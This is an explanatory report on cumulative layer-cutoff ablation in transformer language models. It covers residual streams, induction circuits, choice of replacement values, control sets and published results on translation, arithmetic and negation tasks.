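# Cumulative ablation by layer: what the curves show about where a transformer circuit works and in what order

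## What it means for a circuit to form across depth

Cumulative ablation by layer cutoff is an experiment on trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. The experimenter picks a depth in the model, disables every attention head (or every layer) on one side of it, and measures how much of some behaviour remains. Repeating this at every depth produces a curve of scores against depth, which researchers use as evidence about where in the model the behaviour comes from. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network's internal parts compute its outputs.

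A typical conclusion from a layer-cutoff experiment would be that a circuit "forms around layer 14". This could be misread, because in much of the literature formation is an event in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, for example, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed models through training and found that one kind of attention head emerged abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In a layer-cutoff experiment, the weights are fixed after training, and the circuit "forms" from layer to layer within a single forward pass, the run from input text to prediction.

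### The residual stream and the order of layers

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector; both add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: the original token embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In symbols, close to those that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use for a single position:

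z(ℓ) = z(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here z(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the summed output of that layer's heads, and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

Heads within a layer run in parallel, and each reads the residual stream as it stood when the layer began. A head in layer 5 can therefore use anything that layers 1 to 4 added, but nothing from layer 6 or from other heads in layer 5. (The MLP usually comes after the heads in its layer, so it can use their output.) Layer order limits which components can feed into which, but not how far apart they can be. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, so a head in layer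 20 can directly use something that layer 2 added.

### The induction circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a specified behaviour. The standard example of a circuit whose parts must come in order is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in two-layer models without MLPs. It continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marta Quill", each name being one token, and has now reached "Marta" again. The circuit raises the logit of "Quill" in these steps:

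1. At the position of the earlier "Quill", a previous-token head in layer 1 attends one position back and adds to the stream a record that "Marta" came just before.
2. At the new "Marta", an induction head in layer 2 compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector at each earlier position. The keys now carry the record from layer 1, so the best match is "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" into the stream at the current position, and from there it reaches the output.

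One layer cannot do this. An attention score depends only on the contents of the two positions involved, and before layer 1 has run, the position of "Quill" contains no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that every head could blend each token's key with the key of the previous token. One-layer models, which otherwise gain little from long contexts, then learned to use them. This is decent evidence that ordinary one-layer models fail because no earlier layer has written information about the previous token into each position.

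The required order is relative, so induction heads can sit at different depths in different models. In the small attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, they sit in the last layer, while in their 24-layer and 40-layer models most of them come before the halfway point. Induction heads can also be spread across layers within one model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the five strongest induction heads of GPT-2-large, which lie between layers 16 and 22, so that model may not have a single induction layer.

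### Ablation and the effects it measures

Ablating a component means running the model with that component's output replaced by an uninformative value, such as zero, an average, or its output on some other text. Experimenters often score the result by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small chooses the correct name to a circuit of 26 heads, and measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. At that difference, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

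An ablation can lower the score in different ways, which McGrath and colleagues distinguish using definitions from causal inference. Suppose that in a toy model, head A adds 1 to the logit difference, and a later head B reads A's output and adds 2 more because of it. The score without ablation is then 3.

- The total effect of A is the change when A is ablated and everything after it reacts. The score falls by 3.
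- The direct effect is the change when A is ablated while every other component keeps its intact output. The score falls by 1.
- The indirect effect is the change when A stays intact but the later components take the outputs they would have had after A's ablation. The score falls by 2.

The toy model is linear, so the effects of its parts add up to the total effect. This need not hold in real models, which are nonlinear. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer often lowered the top-ranked token's score by less than the layer's direct effect, because later layers changed their outputs and partly compensated.

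Only a component at the final token position can directly affect the next-token prediction. A component at an earlier position can affect it only if an attention head carries its output forward. The previous-token head in the example works at the position of "Quill", so its effect on the prediction is entirely indirect. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in a two-layer model trained to label images from examples in its context. Removing only the direct path from the layer 1 heads to the output, while holding the layer 2 heads at their intact activations, lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

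Attention heads can have almost no direct effect on a model's output but a large total effect. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, top-choice accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched set of random heads left it at 4.40%. The two-step mechanism predicts this drop, but the baseline accuracy is very low and the result is less clean elsewhere. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating random heads alone lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%.

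### Three things that "appear" can mean

Where a function appears can mean the layer at which the answer becomes readable, the layer by which the model has gathered the necessary information, or the layers the behaviour requires. These layers can be far apart in the same model.

Readability is the easiest to measure. The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and shows which token ranks highest there. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. The result also depends on which lens is used. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens works poorly on several models, including BLOOM, and that a lens with trained parameters extracts clearly better predictions from BLOOM's intermediate layers. For information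 other than the next token, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the residual stream as input.

A model may not be using the information that a probe can decode from it. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B converse with partners of four levels of expertise. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% by chance. They then added the difference in activations between an expert and a less expert partner to the residual stream. Adding it at layer 8 moved a readout at the last layer by 1% of the full difference, while adding it at layer 36 moved the readout by 86%. The study used one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and the readout is itself a probe, but the late insertions also changed about a third of the five most probable next tokens, which the early ones barely changed.

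Poor probe results can also be misleading. In vision transformers trained to count, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping the contents of some middle-layer positions flips the prediction, even though probes recover little about the count from them.

A different experiment is needed to show where a model gathers information. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave models a few example translations and then a new sentence. They blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward, and repeated the test with the block starting one layer later each time. In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, the block no longer harmed French-to-English translation once it started at about layer 14. By that depth the model had extracted the information it used from the examples. The later layers still had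 to process the sentence itself, so the translation was not finished, and the answer might not yet have been readable at layer 14.

Removing layers tests which ones are necessary. Sia and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of one layer at a time in LLaMA 7B. English-to-French translation got worse when they did this around layers 15 to 18, but disabling a single layer's heads near the end did little harm. This kind of ablation can expose a dependence that probing would miss. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, yet erasing the directions that carried it barely reduced accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with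 1 point for a random link. Further interventions indicated that the model does use the depth signal to help steer that link.

Tests of necessity can mislead when heads are redundant. In the image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues, removing the strongest induction head lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head has almost no effect. Yet the model reaches 98% accuracy when the strongest head is the only one left in its layer. Someone who removed heads one by one would conclude that the model barely needs any of them. In larger models, ablating the five strongest induction heads together removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the induction gain, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*.

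### The two sweeps and the retained function

Cumulative ablation gets around some of this redundancy by removing many components at once. This report numbers a model's layers from 1 to L, but many papers and code libraries count from 0, so their layer numbers are one lower. A from-layer sweep is a series of runs, one for each layer ℓ, in which the experimenter ablates the targeted components at layer ℓ and all later layers. An up-to-layer sweep instead ablates them from layer 1 through layer ℓ. The targeted components might be all the heads, or the heads and MLPs together.

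Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks and models, so it helps to rescale them. If S(ℓ) is the score at cutoff ℓ, the retained function is

R(ℓ) = (S(ℓ) − S_all) / (S_intact − S_all)

where S_intact is the score of the intact model and S_all is the score with all targeted components ablated. With made-up numbers: if the intact logit difference is 3.5, full ablation leaves 0.5, and a cutoff at layer 9 leaves 2.0, then R(9) = 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5. Nothing confines R to the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the correct name, and a cutoff that removes such heads while sparing the helpful ones can lift R above 1.

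In a from-layer sweep, an idealised curve stays near 0 for early cutoffs, rises through some band of layers, and levels off near 1. In an up-to-layer sweep, it starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the cutoff moves deeper.

The induction circuit shows how far apart the two curves' transitions can be. In a hypothetical deep model with a single previous-token head in layer 3, a single induction head in layer 8, and no backups, the from-layer curve would stay at 0 for every cutoff up to layer 8, since each of those runs removes the induction head, and jump to 1 at layer 9. The up-to-layer curve would drop from 1 to 0 six layers earlier, at layer 3, where the ablation first removes the previous-token head.

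The choice of targets also determines which sense of "appears" a from-layer sweep tests. Zeroing the output of every head and MLP from layer ℓ onward sends the residual stream unchanged to the unembedding. This is the logit lens, so the curve measures how well the unembedding can read the answer at that depth. Ablating only the heads in those layers leaves the MLPs running but stops information from moving between positions. The score then depends on what information has reached the final position by layer ℓ and whether the remaining MLPs can turn it into an answer.

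## How to run a layer-cutoff ablation

For a model with L layers, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a metric, such as the logit difference.
2. Run the intact model on every prompt. Record the average score, S_intact, and save the activations that will supply the replacement values.
3. For each ℓ from 1 to L, replace the outputs of the targeted components in layers ℓ to L, run the prompts again, and record the average score S(ℓ). This is the from-layer sweep.
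4. For each ℓ from 1 to L, do the same with layers 1 to ℓ. This is the up-to-layer sweep.
5. Take S_all from the run that ablates every layer, and convert each S(ℓ) into R(ℓ).
6. Repeat on fresh prompts, on control sets of components, and on a neutral task.

Each sweep takes about one evaluation of the prompt set per layer. The two sweeps share the run that ablates every layer, so together with the intact run they take 2L evaluations for a model with L layers, which is 24 for the 12-layer GPT-2 small and 160 for an 80-layer model. In the from-layer sweep, layers before the cutoff compute exactly what they compute in the intact model. Each run can therefore save compute by starting from the saved residual stream at the cutoff.

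The shared run also tests the code, because the from-layer run at ℓ = 1 and the up-to-layer run at ℓ = L must give the same score. (With randomly drawn replacement values, they agree only if both runs use the same draws.) Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*. They removed growing sets of heads from 17 models, following various rankings of the heads instead of going layer by layer, and checked their implementation using the fact that every ranking must give the same score once no heads remain. Another simple test is to replace every component's output with its own intact value, which should reproduce S_intact.

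### Prompts, metric and scale

Prompts whose correct answer is a single token are easiest to work with. Pinier and colleagues checked, for each model's tokenizer, that appending the answer to the prompt added exactly one token and left the earlier ones unchanged. Without this check, the metric may score only a fragment of the answer. The prompt should also be the only place where the model can find the answer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so only the first copy helps predict the second. Answers should also vary across prompts. If the answer is always "Paris", a replacement value averaged over those prompts will itself favour "Paris".

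The prompt format is worth testing in a pilot run. When Pinier and colleagues wrapped their pattern puzzles in the chat markup that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct expects, accuracy on the version with symbols rose from 33.5% to 80.5%. A low intact score is a problem because R(ℓ) divides by S_intact − S_all, and when that difference is small, random error in the scores causes large error in R. For the same reason, averaging the scores first and dividing once is safer than computing R for each prompt.

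S_all should be measured, because a metric's floor can differ from what one would expect. Removing the 800 heads with the largest estimated effect on the answer took Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the puzzles' four answer options. Accuracy could fall that low because Pinier and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it ranked first in the whole vocabulary. They also saved the correct token's logit and probability for each run, so they could try other metrics without running the model again. This is worth copying because accuracy and probability flatten near their limits, which can distort a fitted curve.

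When a metric is the difference between two quantities, the results should include both. The communication-map study measures copying by the induction gain, which is the model's average loss on the first block of random tokens minus its loss on the copy. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 30 heads that its author had linked to induction barely changed the first-block loss, from 12.61 nats to 12.41, but raised the loss on the copy from 0.21 to 11.76. The model had stopped copying but was otherwise much as before. In GPT-2-large, ablating the corresponding 184 heads also raised the first-block loss, from 12.56 to 14.73. No model can predict those tokens, so this increase is general damage, which the gain alone would not have shown.

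### What to remove, and at which positions

Removing only the heads suits behaviours that depend on moving information between positions, such as copying. It is less suitable for factual recall, which relies heavily on MLPs that would keep running after the cutoff. Removing the MLPs as well gives a stricter test, but it is likely to break a lot besides the behaviour being tested. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani think it plausible that these blocks do general-purpose work that every task needs. A reasonable default is therefore to remove only the heads, then plot a second curve with both heads and MLPs removed. A much narrower option is to block only the attention to certain tokens, such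 as the worked examples in a translation prompt.

The order of operations within a layer can shift a curve slightly. In GPT-2, a layer's heads write to the stream before its MLP reads from it, so ablating the heads of layer ℓ changes the input of that layer's MLP. In the Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP read the same input, so the first MLP affected is the one in layer ℓ+1. The point of intervention also matters. Pinier and colleagues set a head's output to zero just before the matrix that writes it to the stream. If the model adds a bias after that matrix, this ablation leaves the bias in place, whereas zeroing the attention block's final output removes it.

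The experimenter also has to choose which token positions to ablate. In a from-layer sweep over all heads, this choice doesn't affect the prediction at the last position, as long as that position is included. Once its heads are ablated from layer ℓ onward, nothing computed at other positions in those layers can reach it.

In an up-to-layer sweep, the choice of which positions to ablate can move the transition by several layers. In the hypothetical model with a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 8, ablating at every position makes R drop at layer 3. Ablating only at the final position leaves the previous-token head's output at the earlier position intact, so R stays at 1 until the cutoff reaches layer 8. Ablating at every position, as Pinier and colleagues did, is the simpler default, and a final-position run is a useful addition. If the metric averages over predictions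 at many positions, as the induction gain does, only ablating at every position makes sense.

### What to put in its place

Replacing a component's output can hurt a model's performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads later components. The value may resemble the output for a different input, or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce activations that never occurred in training. This conflict causes off-distribution damage, which can make a component look important even when the information it carried was not.

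Li and Janson compared replacement values on the task in which GPT-2 small has to choose the correct name. They ablated one head or MLP at a time and measured how far each ablation moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model. The table shows how much of that damage remained for the median component under the least harmful constant they could find. It also shows how well each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, which takes replacement values from a matched prompt with different names.

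| Replacement | Value inserted | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | The component's average output on the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
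| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant deletes as much information about the prompt as zero does, since neither depends on the prompt. For the median component, then, zero ablation does about nine times the damage that deletion requires, and the excess is spoofing. No input-independent replacement has lower expected damage than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, and the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

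The main advantage of zero ablation is that it needs no reference data, but it removes the component's average output as well as the variation, and later layers have adapted to that average in training. Mean ablation keeps the average. The communication-map study averages each head's output over prompts and positions, so the head still writes a fixed vector, but that vector contains no information about the input. Averaging separately for each position would preserve positional patterns, which copying may depend on. The choice of reference text also matters. The study took its averages from repeated random blocks when it measured copying and from ordinary text when it measured the loss on ordinary text.

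Resampling replaces a component's output with the output it produces on another prompt. A sweep replaces many components at once, and their values can all come from one donor prompt or each from a different one. Values from a single donor are consistent with each other, but the late heads may then write the donor's answer. Using separate donors prevents any one answer from dominating, though the values may conflict. Counterfactual ablation avoids much of this conflict because the matched prompt shares most of its tokens with the original. It requires a matched prompt for every item, which is easy when the task is to pick a name but hard for most natural text. The shared tokens can also preserve information that the ablation was supposed to remove.

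Optimal ablation learns its constants by gradient descent. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. The best constant for one head may depend on which other heads are ablated, so a sweep would require retraining the constants at each cutoff.

An up-to-layer sweep is more exposed to spoofing than a from-layer sweep. In a from-layer sweep, the intact layers come first and receive normal inputs, so only the final normalisation and any remaining MLPs process the altered stream. In an up-to-layer sweep, every intact layer comes after the ablated ones. A sharp early drop in an up-to-layer curve under zero ablation could therefore mean that the first layers do something essential, or that all later layers received inputs unlike any in training. Normalising the curve does not correct for this, because it fixes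 only the two ends.

Whether an ablation shows an effect can depend on what replaces the original output. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an internal feature that responds to repeated phrases became 57% less active when an attention head's output was set to zero. When the output was replaced with its mean instead, the feature became 7% more active, so the apparent link between head and feature disappeared. The experiment tested only one head and one feature, and it may be an unusually bad case. Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with zero ablation, repeated them with mean ablation, and report that their conclusions held.

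In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that switching between zero, mean and resample ablation may also change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task. But a different circuit doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using input tokens of different frequencies. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections found with tokens of one frequency generally also helped with the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared across most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

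Mean ablation is a sensible default for a layer sweep. It takes little more compute than zeroing and does less damage, and its ranking of components is closer to that of counterfactual ablation. A second curve with another replacement value shows how much the result depends on that choice. If the transition moves by several layers between the two curves, neither position deserves much confidence.

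### The logit lens as the limiting case

When a from-layer sweep removes both heads and MLPs, the effect of the replacement value is easy to write down. In the intact model, the stream after the last layer is

z(L) = z(ℓ−1) + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Setting every bracket to zero leaves z(ℓ−1), the input to the logit lens. The whole sweep therefore needs only one forward pass, because the experimenter can read the residual stream at each depth without rerunning the later layers.

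Replacing the later outputs with constants gives z(ℓ−1) + c(ℓ) instead, where c(ℓ) is the sum of those constants, the same for every prompt. Under mean ablation, c(ℓ) is what the remaining layers add on average. The plain logit lens omits this average, so its early predictions may be poor even when the stream already contains the information that distinguishes the answers. This could partly explain why the logit lens works badly on models such as BLOOM.

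Optimal ablation chooses the constants that bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. If the constants replace the outputs of every later head and MLP, only their sum matters, so training only has to fit 768 numbers per cutoff for GPT-2 small. Li and Janson use optimal ablation to read predictions from intermediate layers, and report that it predicts the model's output better than previous methods.

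Even with the best constant, you can't tell from a low score at layer 10 whether the answer is absent at that layer or present in a form that only the later layers can convert into an output.

### Controls

Removing a large share of a model's heads harms performance regardless of which heads are removed. When Pinier and colleagues removed a random 800 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, median accuracy fell from 71.5% to below 50%. Those 800 heads are equivalent to 12.5 of the model's 80 layers, so a from-layer sweep removes more than that while most of the model is still intact.

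At each cutoff, the simplest control removes as many heads as the layer ablation does, but chooses them at random from the whole model. If the random curve looks like the layer curve, the number of missing heads could explain the result, and the layer curve is weak evidence about depth. The control needs several random draws because their results vary a lot. In GPT-2 small, ablating 24 heads from the induction-linked group destroyed 13.5% of the induction gain, against a median of 5.6% for five random sets, though one of the five destroyed 36.1%.

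A control matched only by number of heads can't show whether the tested heads matter or just their layers. A control matched by layer ablates the same number of other heads in each layer. This is impossible when the sweep removes all heads in a layer, but it works for a sweep over selected heads, such as the suspected induction heads from layer ℓ onward. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of this control in Llama3-70B. They ablated heads in order of their estimated importance for an abstract pattern task, and in the control run they replaced each one with the least important head in its layer. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero in the main run, but in the control run it did so only after they had removed almost all heads. The contrast is impressive, but choosing the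 least important heads makes it as large as possible. Random heads from the same layers would have been a harder test.

Matching by layer can also go wrong when the tested set is large. In Pythia-2.8B, the communication-map study ablated a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads, which destroyed 97.1% of the induction gain. Ablating a control set matched by number destroyed 2.9%, and ablating one matched by layer destroyed 90.5%. But in 17 layers the tested group contained more than half of the heads, leaving too few others for the layer-matched control, and 222 of its 443 heads came from the tested group itself. The 90.5% is therefore not evidence that other heads from those layers would have the same effect. The 2.9% shows that removing 443 heads is not enough by itself to stop the copying, but those heads were distributed differently across layers, so the effect of depth remains unresolved.

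In GPT-Neo-125M, the same study found that ablating 32 random heads from outside the group eliminated 63.5% of the gain. The model is so fragile that its ablation results cannot support conclusions about particular heads, and the study reports this as a caveat.

If the ablated set includes MLPs, the control set should include the same number. MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of the circuits that Li and Subramani extracted, so a random control would replace most of those blocks with single attention heads. Li and Subramani matched their controls by number and type of component, then divided the difference in accuracy between control and circuit ablation by the intact model's accuracy.

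A neutral task guards against a different error, mistaking general breakdown for the loss of one behaviour. Li and Subramani compared how much a task's performance fell when they ablated its own circuit with how much it fell when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. A large drop after ablation would therefore have been almost no evidence that the components served that task in particular. The risk is greater in layer sweeps, which remove far more than a circuit.

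The neutral task should resemble the target in format and intact score but not require the behaviour. For the name task, one option is "When Mary and John went to the store, they bought a loaf of", with "bread" as the answer. The experimenter runs the same sweep on it and compares the two R curves. If both rise over the same layers, those layers may be where the model becomes able to produce any sensible prediction. A rise that appears only for the target is better evidence about the behaviour.

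It also helps to check the loss on ordinary text. Ablating the induction-linked group raised this loss by 0.51 nats in GPT-2 small but by 4.8 nats in GPT-2 large. The random controls were also unusually harmful in GPT-2 large, destroying more than 20% of the induction gain.

### What a report must state

- The model, its number of layers, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, and whether the heads and MLP in a layer run in sequence or in parallel.
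- The number and source of the prompts, their exact format, and any filtering, for instance to prompts that the intact model answers correctly.
- The metric, with S_intact, S_all and the score at every cutoff in raw units as well as the normalised curve.
- The direction of the sweep, and whether the ablation includes the cutoff layer itself.
- The targeted components, the point in the computation where the replacement happens, and the token positions.
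- The replacement value. For a mean, this includes the reference text and whether the average runs over positions; for resampling, whether all values come from one prompt; for optimal ablation, the training data and objective.
- The number of control sets, how they match the tested set, how many components they share with it, and the range of their results.
- The same sweep on a neutral task, and the loss on ordinary text.
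- The variation across prompts, and at least one further curve with a different replacement value.

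## What published cutoff experiments found

Published layer-cutoff experiments differ mostly in what they remove beyond the cutoff. Some researchers block attention to one part of the prompt, while others disable all later attention, only the heads of a suspected circuit, or one type of component in every layer. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different transition layers without contradicting each other.

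### Blocking attention to the context

The 2024 translation experiment was a from-layer sweep that removed only a model's access to example translations, from a chosen layer onward. *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, by Sia, Mueller and Duh, describes a larger version that covers Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned variant, the older GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B, and a second task, code generation. Each translation prompt contained five examples with only "Q:" and "A:" as labels, so a model could identify the task only from the examples or from a written instruction. The metric was BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference. Sia and colleagues repeated every run with five random sets of examples.

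An attention head normally gives each available token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In every layer from the cutoff onward, the mask replaces the scores of the context tokens with an extremely low number, so their weights become zero.

The resulting curves have three phases. When the mask started in the early layers, BLEU was close to 0, and starting it one layer later made little difference. In a band of middle layers, each extra layer of access to the context raised BLEU steeply, and these gains accounted for more than 80% of the model's ceiling score. After that the curves were flat. Sia and colleagues call the start of this plateau the task recognition point, the depth by which the model has identified the task and no longer needs to attend to the context.

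The plateau began at roughly layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo, layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM, and layers 13 to 15 of 32 in the Llama models. For Llama 3.1, the paper elsewhere gives about layer 16 for translation into French and 13 for translation into English. On code generation, the plateau began at layer 19 in StarCoder2 3B, a model trained on code, and between layers 20 and 23 in the 7B version. More examples in the prompt did not shift the plateau in GPT-Neo or BLOOM, and instruction tuning did not shift it in Llama 3.1.

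Other changes did affect the curves. When the mask also covered the query (the sentence to translate), Llama 3.1's score began to rise much later and climbed more slowly, often levelling off only a few layers before the end. When the mask hid the examples but left a written instruction visible, the instruction-tuned Llama did better at early cutoffs than the base model, presumably because it could get the task from the instruction. An early plateau can therefore mean that the mask left a second source of the same information visible.

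The sharp rise also disappeared when a model was bad at the task. Llama 2 wrote poor code, and its curve on code generation rose only gradually. If the intact model's score is low, ablation can't lower it by much, so the curve can't contain large jumps in raw units. Sia and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 recognises the coding task gradually. They also point out that a model may recognise a task and still perform it badly, and their metric measures performance.

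A separate experiment supports their reading of the translation curves. Sia and colleagues trained a small add-on to one layer of Llama 3.1 at a time, with the rest of the model frozen, and then asked for translations without examples or instructions. Without this training, the model continued the text in the source language. With 400 training sentences for French to English, the training worked best in about layers 10 to 15, around or just before the depth where the masking curve levels off. So few sentences could hardly have taught the model French. The add-on more likely supplied the missing information about which task to do, and did so best at the depths where examples would normally supply it.

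Masking disables much less than removing heads does. A masked head still runs and can attend to the source sentence and to the words already produced, and the MLPs stay in place. To test whether the heads themselves were dispensable, Sia and colleagues trained an on/off gate for each head in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, with a penalty for every open gate. Only about 10% of the gates closed. The plateau therefore shows that late attention to the examples is dispensable, but it does not show whether the late heads are.

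The GPT-Neo results show why cumulative ablation matters. Disabling all the heads in a single layer hurt translation most at around layers 10 to 15 and had little effect from about layer 15 onward. But blocking the context in every layer after a cutoff still hurt translation until the cutoff reached about layer 25. The comparison is loose because the interventions differ, but several layers between 15 and 25 may read the same information from the examples, and this redundancy would explain the gap.

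*Where does In-context Learning Happen* treats each task as a unit. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) later applied the same mask to composite tasks, which combine subtasks, in several models including Llama-3.1-8B. It reports that the models learn different subtasks at different layers. A composite task may therefore have several recognition points, which a single transition layer would describe badly. The paper supports its finding with a second method, copying activations from one task's run into another's, which found subtask-specific vectors at the final token position.

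### Disabling all later attention

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) comes closer to the standard from-layer sweep over heads. The task is three-digit addition in a 32-layer Llama-3 model. For each starting layer, the experiment zeroes the output of every attention block from that layer through layer 32, at all token positions, and leaves the MLPs and normalisation running. The test set contains only problems that the intact model answers correctly, so the intact accuracy is 100%.

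Accuracy collapsed when the ablation started at layer 16 or earlier and was essentially unchanged when it started at layer 17 or later, a far sharper transition than in the translation experiments. The lack of change is particularly good evidence, because off-distribution damage from zeroing could explain a drop in accuracy but not the absence of one after the removal of 16 layers of attention. General damage is also unlikely to explain the drop, because the runs starting at layers 16 and 17 differ by a single attention block.

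The paper concludes that by the end of layer 16 the last token position has received everything it needs from the rest of the prompt, and that later layers only transform what is already there. Swapping residual streams between addition problems gave the same boundary. The test set leaves out problems the model gets wrong, so the boundary applies to successful additions.

Layer 17 here is more comparable to the translation runs in which Sia and colleagues masked the query, because disabling all attention also cuts off the query. The plateau at layers 13 to 16 came from runs whose mask left the query visible. With the query masked, Llama 3.1 often needed attention until a few layers before the end. This makes sense, because a model that is translating has to keep referring to the source sentence as it writes, whereas the addition model produces its answer in one token.

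### Scores that rise when later attention is removed

In both of these experiments, a cutoff at best matched the intact model. On questions with negation, however, cutting off the later attention made models more accurate. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might be "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", while the other has "indeed" in place of "not". A model answers the negated prompt correctly if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog".

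The intact models scored between 91.8% and 96.5% on the positive prompts but only between 45.2% and 57.6% on the negated ones. Switching from the positive to the negated prompt still moved the logit difference towards the right answer for the negated version in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough to favour that answer.

To find the obstacle, Zhou and colleagues used a replacement they call an attention sink. From the cutoff to the last layer, each token can attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which is a start marker without content. Heads still run but can't bring in information from the other words. The intervention is fairly mild, since in the intact models 64% to 80% of the final position's attention already goes to these two tokens. They made it cumulative to match the logit lens, which skips all later layers, and compared the two methods. The table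 gives accuracy on the negated prompts, with the best cutoff for each method.

| Model | Layers | Intact | Later attention sunk | Best cutoff | Logit lens | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 32 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 | 53.6% | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 | 59.4% | 24 |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 | 59.6% | 25 |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 | 59.7% | 27 |
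| Mistral-v0.1 | 32 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 | 61.6% | 17 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 | 61.6% | 21 |

Removing later attention raised accuracy in all six models, by 7.8 to 20.7 percentage points. These gains are somewhat overstated because the best cutoff for each model was chosen on the same prompts used to measure the gain. The 648 prompt pairs also come from only 162 distinct questions. Choosing the best cutoff could explain part of the gain in the two Qwen models, but could hardly explain a rise of 15 to 20 points in the others.

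A simple change in bias doesn't explain the result either. At the cutoff that was best for the negated prompts, accuracy on the positive prompts was already close to its value in the intact model. It should have fallen if the ablation had merely made models favour words like "dog" over words like "frog" in every prompt.

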